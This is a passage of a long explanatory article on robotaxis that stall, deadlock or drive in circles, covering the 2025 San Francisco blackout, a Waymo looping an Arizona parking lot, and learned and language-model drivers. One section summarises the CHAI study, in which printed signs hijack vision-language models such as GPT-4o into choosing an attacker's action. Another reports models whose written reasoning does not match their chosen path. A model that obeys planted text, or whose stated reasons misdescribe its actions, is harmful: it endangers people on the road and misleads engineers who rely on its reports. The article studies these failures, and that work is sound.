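STCLocker reported 188.2 deadlocks, compared with 58.8 for DoppelTest, the best of the alternatives. Only about half of the 188.2 were real, but STCLocker still found almost three times as many confirmed deadlocks as DoppelTest. Its advantage was much larger with Roach than with OpenCDA. The comparison favors STCLocker because DoppelTest was not searching for deadlocks.

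When the researchers switched off the adjustment of starting times, the number of flagged deadlocks fell from 65.4 to 37.4 with Roach and from 122.8 to 99.4 with OpenCDA. Cars that arrive together are more likely to stop for each other, as one would expect if the deadlocks come from symmetry.

Although its cars can communicate, OpenCDA had more flagged deadlocks than Roach. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are brittle and depend too much on which car decides first. In one highway merge, a car slowed down to join a group behind the leader, while the leader slowed down to avoid the joining car, until both stopped. But the two systems were nearly equal in confirmed cases, with 46.4 for Roach and 48.2 for OpenCDA. It is therefore safer to conclude that communication did not prevent deadlocks than that it caused more of them.

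These figures don't show how often deadlocks happen on real streets, because the program was trying to cause them. The simulator also gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings, and neither system drives a commercial robotaxi. A car that stands still for 5 seconds may start moving again later, which is one reason the researchers checked the recordings.

### The San Francisco power cut

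In the power cut of 20 December 2025, the cars were waiting for remote staff as well as for each other, because they had overwhelmed the staff with requests to confirm that dark junctions were safe to cross. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when it had just begun operating, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at such signals, the cars would have crossed most of them without a long stop.

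Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, and the average was about 1.9 stops per car. News reports and officials sometimes misreported the more than 1,500 stops as that many stalled cars. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this.

A small shortage of staff can quickly cause long waits. Suppose Waymo's 70 or so remote agents each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute, and that 100 a minute normally arrive. Nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 10 minutes there are 600 unanswered requests, and a car that sends a new one has to wait more than four minutes. (Only the number of agents is real.)

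Identical software makes such surges more likely. Suppose 800 human drivers each have a 5% chance of hesitating for a long time at a dark signal, independently of one another. About 40 of them will hesitate in a typical power cut. Now suppose 800 robotaxis share a rule that makes them all hesitate in 5% of power cuts and never in the rest. The average is still 40 cars per power cut, but the actual number is always either 0 or 800. If a company hires only enough staff to handle the average, they will have nothing to do in most power cuts and far too much in the others. Waymo's fleet was less uniform than this, since only some cars asked for confirmation at any given signal. But all of them had the same rule about when to ask, and the blackout put hundreds of them in the situation the rule covered at about the same time.

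The 50 cars that pranksters summoned to a dead end also arrived together, but that was because the pranksters coordinated their orders, which would have worked even if the cars had run different software.

The cars also made the backlog worse by blocking one another. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

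Suppose five Waymos are lined up at a dark traffic signal, and each has sent staff a request for confirmation. If staff answer the front car last, the first four answers don't get any car moving, because the other cars are stuck behind it. A dispatcher who could see the whole line would answer the front car first, so it could leave at once, and might not need to answer the others separately.

In a wait-for graph that included the remote staff, most arrows would lead from a car to the staff, either directly or through the cars ahead. The staff were not waiting for the cars, so these arrows would form no loop. This is consistent with the fact that nearly all the long stops ended with the car driving on. Some of the rest may have been true deadlocks, but Waymo has not published a breakdown that would show whether any were.

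Smith also considered that the power cut might have interrupted the cars' wireless connection, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account, published a few days after the event, supports the backlog explanation instead. Philip Koopman took a similar view in Fortune, calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Both the software and the management seem to have contributed, because the software generated the requests and the company had not planned for so many.

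According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, delayed Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electrical substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication. The company said it had updated the whole fleet to handle unlit traffic lights better and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added. An advantage of identical software is that one update can correct the same mistake in every car, which is impossible with human drivers. From July 2026, a state law also required companies to connect first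 responders with a human operator within 30 seconds.

The update addresses the problem that stopped the cars in December, but another emergency could stop them all for a different reason. Koopman's example was an earthquake, which could stop thousands of robotaxis just when ambulances and fire engines need the roads. Engineers can't write a rule for every emergency in advance. Extra staff and a way to decide which cars to free first would help whatever the cause.

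## Cars that drive in circles

Most of the failures so far ended with a car standing still. A robotaxi can also keep driving without getting anywhere, which is a livelock even if only one car is involved. In the best-known case, a ride to an Arizona airport in December 2024, the car's sensing, steering and braking all seem to have worked.

### Eight laps of a parking lot

On Monday 9 December, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, got into a Waymo in Scottsdale to catch a flight from Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport, and the car began circling a parking lot. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that Johns, who had taken a Waymo only once before, first suspected a friend of playing a prank on him. He was getting dizzy by the fourth lap and counted eight in all. Waymo says the circling lasted about five minutes, according to Gizmodo's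 *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight*, and Johns told Lake that the problem took five to seven minutes to solve.

During the ride, a support agent told him over the car's speakers that she had received a notification that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue", as heard in Johns's video. She asked him to open the Waymo app, and he asked why she couldn't take over the car herself. "I don't have an option to control the car," she replied, according to NBC News' *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles*. She then said she was trying to pull it over. Bacon reports in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* that two screens in the car showed messages that it was pausing the ride and "finding a spot".

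The same car then drove Johns to the airport, and Waymo did not charge him. The company said a regularly scheduled software update later fixed the problem, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong. The agent's phrase "routing issue" suggests a fault in the route planner, though support staff may use that label for any car that strays from its route.

### Where the accounts conflict

Johns did not miss his flight, although he first wrote on LinkedIn that he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) repeated his claim. The newspaper corrected the story on 6 January, and Johns changed his post to say that he had almost missed the flight.

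The same article describes the recording as Johns's call to Waymo to report the circling. But Johns told Bacon that he had not contacted support and that Waymo had called him. The agent's remark about a notification supports his version. Who placed the call matters more than the flight, because a call from Waymo means that some part of its system had detected a problem before Johns complained.

Reports also differ on how the loop ended. Waymo told Fox Business that its support team stopped the circling (*Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*). Perez and Fioresi's *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot* also credits the agent. KTRK-TV's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) says Johns "figured out a fix" but does not describe it. The local station CW Omaha says the car stopped after Waymo told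 Johns to stop it through the app.

These accounts could both be true if Johns followed the agent's instructions. He could then call it his fix, and Waymo could credit its support team. But the messages on the screens are also consistent with the agent sending a command herself, so it's unclear which of them stopped the car.

The agent said she couldn't control the car, and Waymo says support stopped it. Both can be true, because remote staff can signal a car to pull over without steering it. The car then had to find a place to stop, which may explain part of the delay, though this should not have taken long in a parking lot.

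Johns says in the video that he has his seat belt on and can't get out, and several headlines described him as trapped. He probably meant that he couldn't get out of a moving car, since none of the reports mentions locked doors or an attempt to open them. He told KTRK-TV he had wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth lap. That might not have helped quickly, since the police officer in Austin needed nearly a minute to take over a stationary car.

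### How replanning can produce a loop

When a route fails, the route planner chooses another. This normally gets the car to its destination, but the car can get stuck in a loop if the software discards information from earlier attempts.

The following example is an illustration, not Waymo's explanation of Johns's ride. A car has to leave a parking lot whose two exits, A and B, are 20 seconds apart and blocked by barriers. When the car reaches a blocked exit, the software records the blockage and the route planner sends the car to the other exit. The software deletes each record after a fixed time. The table shows what happens if that time is 15 seconds and if it is 60.

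| Time | Where the car is | Records last 15 seconds | Records last 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Exit A, blocked | Drives to B | Drives to B |
| 20 s | Exit B, blocked | The record of A has expired, so it drives to A | The record of A is still there, so it asks for help |
| 40 s | Exit A, blocked | The record of B has expired, so it drives to B | Waits for an answer |

If its records of blocked exits last only 15 seconds, the car drives back and forth between the exits until a barrier opens or the battery runs out. Each decision is reasonable given its records, because an exit that may be open is better than one that is certainly blocked. The car resembles the digger wasp in a well-known anecdote, which inspects its burrow again every time somebody moves its prey.

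The records have to outlast the drive from the first exit to the last. If *n* blocked exits lie 20 seconds apart around a lot, the car reaches the last one 20(*n* − 1) seconds after the first. Records that last 60 seconds are therefore enough for three exits, where the drive takes 40 seconds, but not for five, where it takes 80.

Many blockages are temporary, so a car that never deleted its records would keep avoiding an exit that a delivery van had blocked for half a minute. One compromise is to keep a record for longer each time the car finds the same exit blocked again. If the records last 15 seconds the first time and 30 seconds the second, the car finds A blocked again at 40 seconds and B at 60. The second record of A lasts until 70 seconds, so at B the car has no exit left to try and requests help.

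Johns's car drove in circles instead of back and forth, and a conflict between two planners could more easily cause this. In another hypothetical example, the route planner sends the car to an exit, but the behavioural planner rejects the turn because the gap appears too narrow. The car drives past, and the route planner calculates the quickest way back to the same exit, which is another lap of the lot. The lane-change fault that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo was a similar conflict.

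If a lap takes 40 seconds and a detour through another exit takes 240, a planner that compares only these two times will always choose another lap, even after eight laps have used up 320 seconds. To get out, it has to count its failed attempts, just as a car in the salt ring has to count the time it has already waited. If each failure adds a penalty of 60 seconds, the planner treats the next lap as taking 40 + 60*n* seconds after *n* failures. That is 220 seconds after three failures, so the car tries once more, and 280 after four, so it takes the detour.

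Johns's car eventually left the lot, so at least one exit must have been usable by then. Blocked exits are therefore a less likely cause of his loop, though a blockage may have cleared or the staff may have suggested a way out.

In both illustrations, the software detects everything around the car correctly. A human driver who passed the same row of parked cars for the third time would realise that the plan wasn't working. The software can't realise this, but a longer-lasting record or a growing penalty would still get the car out of the loop.

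### What a progress monitor would detect

A longer-lasting record and a penalty each fix a different kind of loop. A progress monitor is more general because it checks whether the car is getting closer to its destination and doesn't need to identify why it isn't.

A simple monitor could store the lowest remaining driving time of the trip so far and raise an alarm after two minutes without a new low. For example, a car reaches an exit with 12 minutes left to drive, fails to take it and starts a 40-second lap. The remaining time jumps to 12 minutes 40 seconds at the start of each lap and falls back to 12 minutes by the end. It never drops below 12 minutes, so the alarm goes off after three laps.

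A traffic jam would set off the same alarm. The monitor can tell a jam from circling by how far the car has driven since the last low, which might be 20 m in a jam and 450 m over three laps. A long detour also adds distance, but it does not take the car past the same spot in the same direction three times.

Repeated laps aren't always a fault. A robotaxi may circle the block because its passenger is late and there is nowhere to wait. Engineers therefore have to decide how soon a monitor should alert staff. Early alerts would include more false alarms, but later ones would leave some passengers going in circles for longer.

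The alarm also has to make the car either rule out the exit that failed or request help from a person. If it only makes the route planner recalculate the route, the planner will have the same information as before and will probably choose the same lap.

Waymo evidently had some check of this kind in 2024, since the agent received a notification. It has not said what the check measured, and the reports don't give the lap on which the call came. Philip Koopman argues in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, that robotaxis often don't detect that they are in trouble and so don't request help. Waymo says that unusual cases are becoming rarer as it expands. Johns's ride was an exception to Koopman's point, but detecting the trouble was not enough, because the agent still struggled to stop the car.

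A passenger can alert support if the software does not, but this helps only if someone answers. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a closed highway lane in May 2026. He told the New York Times that he pressed the support button and nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own.

Gizmodo cites a Jalopnik report, also from December 2024, about an empty Waymo that appeared to be stuck in an Arizona roundabout and went around it at least 37 times.

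### The dead end on 15th Avenue

People who live on a street can see what looks like a loop even when no single car is looping. In the autumn of 2021, Waymo's cars kept driving into a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning around and leaving. These were test cars with human drivers still on board in case of emergency, not robotaxis.

In CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, resident Jennifer King says that up to 50 cars came on some days and that they arrived "literally every five minutes". At that rate, 50 cars would arrive in just over four hours, so she was presumably describing the busiest part of the day. Local television filmed two of the cars trying to turn around at the same time.

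Waymo said the cars were obeying the rules of the road. Lake Street, which crosses 15th Avenue just before the dead end, was one of San Francisco's Slow Streets, where the city limited through traffic to make room for pedestrians and cyclists. Crowe (2021), in *Why Waymo's cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*, explains that barriers kept through traffic off Lake Street in both directions. Any car going north on 15th Avenue therefore had to make a U-turn at some point.

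This explains why the cars turned around, but not why so many drove into the block. Vice suspected that they were heading for Park Presidio Boulevard, a block and a half to the east, and had been routed along Lake Street before they detected that they couldn't use it. A Waymo spokesperson denied this, saying that the company had picked the street as one it wanted to "drive and learn from" and that there was no fault to fix. Trips there had increased because Waymo was testing more throughout the city. It had announced a large expansion on 24 August, about when the residents began to notice the cars.

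If Waymo's explanation is right, the driving system did not fail. If Vice was right, the route planner had a mild version of the fault in the two-exit example, because it kept routing cars through the street after earlier cars had encountered the closure. The remedy would be a record of closures that all the cars share. In either case, the cars got out of the block without help, and nothing in the reports suggests that any single car was caught in a loop.

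### Fifty empty cars on Battleview Drive

In May 2026, large groups of empty Waymos began driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in the Buckhead area of Atlanta. A neighbour told the local station WSB-TV that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. Residents had first noticed Waymos there about two months earlier, but the large groups had appeared only in the last couple of weeks. When the station's reporter visited in mid-morning, he or she saw only one, with a person in the driver's seat.

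One resident put a sign in the street, a neon figure with a flag that warns drivers about children. It kept the Waymos out of the turning area at the end, and at one point eight of them got stuck trying to turn around. A car can turn in a single sweep there, but in the street it has to reverse, and the cars behind it may leave no room. Two cars deadlock if the first waits for the second to back up while the second waits for the first to leave. The reports don't describe how the eight cars got out, so they may just have been turning around very slowly.

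News reports said that the cars were "circling", which could mean that each car turned around once in the cul-de-sac or that the same cars kept coming back. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) describes footage of cars that drove down the street, circled the cul-de-sac and drove back up. It's unclear from the footage whether the same cars then came back.

Fifty passes in an hour is one every 72 seconds. Fifty cars passing once each would produce this rate, and so would five cars each returning every six minutes.

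Most of the evidence suggests that many different cars were involved. Eight were stuck there at the same time, so it can't have been just one or two cars circling. The videos in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* show more than a dozen cars entering, turning and leaving, although a returning car would look like a new one.

The only testimony that cars repeated the trip comes from Deborah Childers, who lives nearby. "It's like three or maybe four. They do the same loop," she told another local station, according to The Washington Times (2026). To make 50 passes in an hour, each of four cars would have to return about every five minutes, which is possible on a short street. But she may have meant that three or four cars at a time followed the same path. A list of licence plates from one morning would show whether the same cars returned.

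The answer would also show where to look for the fault. If a few cars kept returning, each had enough information to detect the repetition, but the monitor in the earlier example would not have helped much, because an empty car waiting for work may have no destination to make progress towards. If 50 cars came once each, no individual car did anything strange, and only the system that positions the fleet could have detected the problem, by counting the cars it was sending to one dead end. The same was true of the 50 cars that Riley Walz's friends ordered in San Francisco, although the cars in Atlanta were not ordered as a prank.

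Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that it keeps cars near busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand. It said it had worked with its "fleet partner" to correct the routing, but did not say what caused the problem or how many cars were affected. ClubAlfa, a car website, notes that Battleview Drive is near the northern edge of Waymo's Atlanta service area and suggests that this may have contributed. For example, a waiting car that must not leave the area might use the last dead end before the boundary to turn back. But a boundary that had been there for months would not by itself explain why the large groups appeared so suddenly.

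### The garage where cars got more stuck

In 2025 Waymo took over the first two floors of the garage at SoMa Grand, a San Francisco condominium building. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving San Francisco Condo Residents Mad*, which retells a June 2026 San Francisco Standard report, says the cars often got stuck in the tight space and a worker had to drive them out. Sometimes a car made tiny turns back and forth to free itself and got more stuck.

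Waymo has not explained the shuffling, but simple geometry suggests how it could happen. A car that drives a distance *s* along a circle of radius *R* turns by *s*/*R* radians. If *R* is 6 m and the car has 0.8 m of free space, each move turns it by 0.8/6 = 0.13 radians, or almost 8 degrees, and a quarter turn takes about 12 moves. If the planner keeps a safety buffer of 0.3 m at each end, only 0.2 m is left, so each move turns the car by about 2 degrees and the quarter turn takes nearly 50 moves.

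A car partway through a turn also takes up more of the aisle's width than it did at the start. For illustration, a car 4.7 m long and 2 m wide takes up 2 m when it is parallel to the walls, but 4.7 × sin 30° + 2 × cos 30° = 4.1 m when it is at an angle of 30 degrees. If it runs out of space at that point, it has less room on each side than when it began, and it blocks the aisle.

The car can escape by undoing the turn and trying again from a better position. This takes it further from its goal at first, so a planner that accepts only moves that bring the car closer will never do it. A progress monitor could detect the problem by counting changes of direction. A car that has switched between forward and reverse ten times but turned only a few degrees probably needs a different plan.

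One tenant said the cars blocked the way for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Fighting Residents for Parking Spots* describes a resident who was late for work after waiting 20 minutes behind a group of Waymos, one of which had apparently gotten stuck. Residents would have faced some delays even if every car had driven perfectly, because as many as a dozen lined up at the exit when the fleet left to pick up passengers.

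Waymo brought in extra parking staff and installed mirrors and speed bumps. The mirrors may help human drivers see around corners, but they don't give robotaxis more space to turn. Removing cars does create that space, and Waymo pulled many out of the garage after the San Francisco Standard began asking about the complaints.

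## What learned and language-model drivers change

Programmers chose the 40 cm safety buffer that made Apollo stop for two cardboard boxes. Newer driving systems learn much of their planning from recordings of real driving, so they may have no preset buffer. This should let them avoid some of the traps described so far. But in simulation, learned drivers often make the opposite mistake and keep going when they should stop.

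### Programmed, end-to-end and language-model drivers

A programmed planner follows rules that people wrote, such as Apollo's minimum width for a gap. An end-to-end network turns camera images, sometimes combined with lidar, directly into a path for the next few seconds. Engineers usually train it to imitate recorded drives, adjusting it so that the path it outputs at each moment is closer to the one the recorded car took. If the recorded cars often drove through narrow gaps, the network will probably do so too.

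*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes 64 paths at once. For each path, the network finds the parts of the camera images that a 3 m wide corridor would cover, examines them closely and scores the path. If a box stands just outside each edge of a 2.7 m lane, the corridor is wide enough to include the edge of each box. But the boxes only influence the score, and no fixed threshold makes the network treat the lane as blocked.

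Systems that learn to drive by imitation need examples, and hardly any recordings show a driver with a traffic cone on the hood. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes rare events as "too sparse for ordinary imitation".

A vision-language model may help here, because its training on images and text from outside driving has taught it what cones and cardboard boxes are. It can describe a scene in words, and engineers can use the description to guide the car's path. If the model also produces the path, researchers call it a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

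### How Waymo and other makers use language models

In October 2024 Waymo presented EMMA, a research model it built on Google's Gemini (Waymo, 2024). According to *EMMA* (2024), the model turns camera images directly into a path for the car, a list of objects and a layout of the road, all written as plain text.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes more of a hybrid system for its robotaxis. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Gemini and then on Waymo's own driving data, interprets rare scenes. A third part uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

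Waymo gives a vehicle on fire as an example of a rare scene. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a check for obstacles would let the car drive past. The language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes a system diagram that lists "rationales" among the outputs, so the model apparently also produces reasons.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds another use, interpreting a police officer's hand signals at a collision. In the same post, Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end network as a "black box" whose decisions are hard to understand, so it has a separate validation layer check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and block any that fails.

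The validation layer could bring back the trap of Bridle's salt ring. A learned planner might propose a path out of the ring, and the layer might reject it because it crosses a solid line. Waymo's cars do cross double yellow lines to pass delivery trucks, so the layer must allow some exceptions, but Waymo hasn't published them.

The language model has not ended confusion on real streets either. Waymo described it almost a year before its cars queued behind a van on Brannan Street and drove into closed freeway lanes in November 2026. It's unclear whether the model misjudged those scenes, had too little influence on the path or played no part. Waymo also prepares its cars for scenes they have never encountered by simulating what Waymo (2026) calls the "impossible", but a simulator helps only with situations that a person or program has created.

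Other makers have built similar systems. *HMVLM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Chinese company Haomo.AI, in which a fast controller steers and brakes while a slower language model issues intentions such as yielding to a pedestrian. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes down which features of the scene justify its decision before it produces a path. Compared with a version without written reasoning, it planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in simulation. It produces a plan in 99 milliseconds, and Nvidia has driven a car with it on city streets.

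### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

The main public test of such drivers on rare scenes is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 4,021 short recordings of situations such as odd construction zones, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search picked out about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, so the scenes represent about 0.03% of ordinary driving.

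The driver under test receives camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, then plans the next five seconds. Human raters have already given each of three possible paths a score from 0 to 10. A plan within the allowed distance of one of these paths gets that path's score, *s*. A plan further away gets *s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1), where *r* is its distance from the path divided by the allowed distance.

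For example, a car travelling at 11 m/s or more can be up to 1.8 m to the side of the rated path after five seconds without losing points. If it is 2.16 m to the side, *r* is 1.2, and a path worth 10 points yields 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. The score is the average of the results at three and five seconds, and no plan gets less than 4.

This method can miss a needless stop. Suppose the best path creeps past an obstacle at 0.5 m/s and is worth 10 points. At that speed, a plan can trail the path by up to 2 m after three seconds and 3.6 m after five without losing points. A car that doesn't move trails by only 1.5 m and 2.5 m, so it also gets 10. The test also can't show whether a car would get stranded or stuck in a loop, because it covers only five seconds and the car never drives the path.

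*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. The highest published score appears to be in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which used Nvidia's newer Alpamayo 1.5. The table compares these results on the test set, whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden.

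| Driver | Published | Uses a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMVLM (Wang and colleagues) | June 2025 | Yes | 7.74 |
| Poutine (Rowe and colleagues) | June 2025 | Yes | 7.99 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*) | October 2026 | Yes | 8.14 |
| GGDriver (Sun and colleagues) | November 2026 | No | 8.11 |

GGDriver has no language model but scored almost as high as Alpamayo 1.5, so a driver can do well on this test without one. General knowledge is also not enough to drive. In Rowe and colleagues' experiments, which used a separate validation set, two general-purpose models not trained to drive scored only 5.4 and 5.6.

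On the same set, the recorded cars' own paths scored 8.13, and an early version of Poutine scored 8.12. That version scored only 7.91 on the hidden test, so 8.13 isn't a reliable benchmark for the scores in the table. Even matching it would only mean that a model planned five seconds of driving as well as the recorded drivers did, and some of those were Waymo's own driving systems.

### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

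Language helped the driving model Poutine more during training than during planning. Adding written scene descriptions to its training data raised its score from 7.94 to 8.12, but having it also write out its reasoning before each plan lowered the score slightly, to 8.08.

The Alpamayo 1.5 experiment adjusted how strongly the written reasoning influenced the path at each step of the calculation. This raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30 on scenes held back from training. The gain is small, but it suggests that the best amount of influence varies.

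In some driving models, the content of the reasoning has little effect on the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edited the reasoning of four models and checked whether the path changed to match. In two of them, the path depended more on whether there was any reasoning, or on its surface form, than on its driving content. The paper also removed objects from the images. The models could revise their explanations to match, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre in the new explanation.

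A robotaxi could correctly report that a cone is harmless and still stop for it. An engineer who read only the report would think the model had handled the cone well.

### Drivers that don't stop

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how seven learned drivers cope with unfamiliar scenes in a simulator, where the car carries out its own decisions, unlike in Waymo's test. The researchers built 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar situation and the other a changed version of it. Some changes should have made no difference, such as a construction cone in the next lane. Others called for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

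Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The success rate of SimLingo, a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. Orion, which also contains a language model, had the smallest drop of the seven models, but it succeeded on only 52% of the familiar routes.

When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, several drivers failed to stop. One of them, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. The scores of the four best learned drivers fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, even though it has lidar. A car with lidar stopped at a similar wall in Mark Rober's video, but a network can learn to ignore what its lidar detects.

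Two of the planners received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so sensor errors can't explain their lower scores. PlanT 2.0, which is learned, fell from 85% to 58%, while a programmed planner fell only from 97% to 95%. This comparison favours the programmed planner, because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes. It shows that rules can work very well in situations they were written for, but it doesn't show how they would handle unexpected ones.

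Learned drivers fail this way partly because they pick up shortcuts in training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an openly published driving network, describes two, one of which is to keep the current speed. Most driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later very well. A network that relies on this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

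The same shortcut could also cause a needless stop. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording has 10 frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the car is still stationary in the next frame. A network that always predicts "stay stopped" is therefore right 99.7% of the time, and wrong only when the car should go.

The other shortcut is to steer towards the next point marking the route, which is easier than interpreting the scene. A network may do this even if the point lies off the road. This fault would get a car out of the salt ring, because it would drive straight over the salt towards the next point. But the car might cross a line that separates it from oncoming traffic in the same way.

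KE:SAI reduces both faults by initially withholding information that the network could rely on too heavily. The network learns to interpret images before it receives the car's speed, and it learns to drive before it receives any route points. Once route points are introduced, training still omits each of the three with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples contain none (0.91³).

### Signs that mislead a model that can read

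Sato and colleagues' road patch distorted the lane the software detected. A driver that includes a language model can also fail by reading a sign correctly and following an instruction it should have ignored.

In *CHAI* (short for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to design signs that would make a model choose a particular wrong action. They tested two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. Simple signs with an ordinary command often failed.

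For the driving test, the researchers digitally inserted the signs into recorded street images. On images they had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL chose it 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one, so the signs raised its rate by only 18 percentage points.

The researchers also printed signs and photographed them using the camera on a small robot car with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o output the command to proceed in 88% or 93% of cases, depending on where the sign was, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54% or 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. In a simulator, a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of its landings.

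GPT-4o detected the obstacle and mentioned in its written reasoning that the car might collide with something, but it gave the sign too much weight and took it as evidence that it was safe to go. A human driver would wonder who had put up the sign and why it contradicted what was plainly visible.

Making the car ignore text as a defence would also make it ignore a detour notice or a road worker holding a stop sign, which are among the rare situations that language models are supposed to help with. Accepting instructions only from authorised people is difficult too, since a car can't know in advance everyone who may legitimately direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances.

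A validation layer like Waymo's would probably block the most dangerous results, because it would reject a path into a pedestrian regardless of any sign. It would be less useful against a sign that made the car wait or take a detour, because stopping rarely breaks a physical limit or a traffic law. A misleading sign might therefore be more likely to strand a robotaxi than to make it crash.

None of these experiments used a commercial robotaxi or a model trained specifically for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Waymo's language model also shares control with other parts of the system. No one seems to have publicly tested whether a written sign can mislead a robotaxi in service.

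### Which of the old traps remain

A learned driver should do better wherever a crude threshold caused the failure. It has no fixed buffer that makes it treat an empty lane as blocked, and it can use the whole scene to judge whether a truck is parked or queuing. The salt ring should trap it only if a separate layer forbids crossing the line. These are predictions, because nobody seems to have published a test of the boxes or the ring on a robotaxi with a learned planner.

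The cone on the hood would still be a problem because the car can't remove it, but a language model might at least infer that the car can pull over safely.

Learned drivers would not fix failures caused by company policy or the dispatch system, such as those in the attack on Doug Fulop's car and Riley Walz's prank. A better planner could find a safe way to back away from an attacker, but the company would have to let the car use it. A more capable driver might need less help at junctions where a power cut has turned off the traffic lights, but its maker would still decide when it must get help.

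Two cars driven by the same neural network can still block each other. STCLocker found such deadlocks in Roach, a learned driver, so learning alone does not prevent them.

Driving in circles may be the hardest of the old failures for these networks to detect. Mike Johns's car took about 38 seconds for each lap of the parking lot. KE:SAI's network receives the current camera image and one from a second earlier, and the drivers in Waymo's test receive four seconds of past movement. Because this history covers much less than a lap, a network can't detect that it has passed the same parked cars before, however well it recognises them. Engineers would have to give it a longer memory or add a progress monitor, as they would with a programmed planner. Waymo has not said how long its own system's memory is.

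## Does easy confusion show a lack of understanding?

A robotaxi that keeps circling a parking lot has failed, and people disagree about what this implies for the rest of its driving. If the car only lacks a memory of its last lap, an engineer can add one. But many people suspect that a car so easily confused never understood the street, even when it was driving well.

### The argument from easy defeat

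Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Simple things, such as a traffic cone or a parking lot, have defeated robotaxis until somebody helped.
2. Anyone who understood these situations would have got out of them quickly.
3. So the robotaxis did not understand these situations.
4. A driver who doesn't understand such simple situations doesn't understand harder ones either, and must get through them by relying on surface regularities.
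5. So robotaxis have only a shallow understanding of the streets they drive on.

The cone protests and Mike Johns's ride support the claim that simple things defeat robotaxis, though nobody seems to have tried the salt ring or the cardboard boxes on a robotaxi in service. The other two assumptions are more doubtful. One is that understanding would have freed the car, and the other is that a failure in a simple case shows how the car copes with difficult ones.

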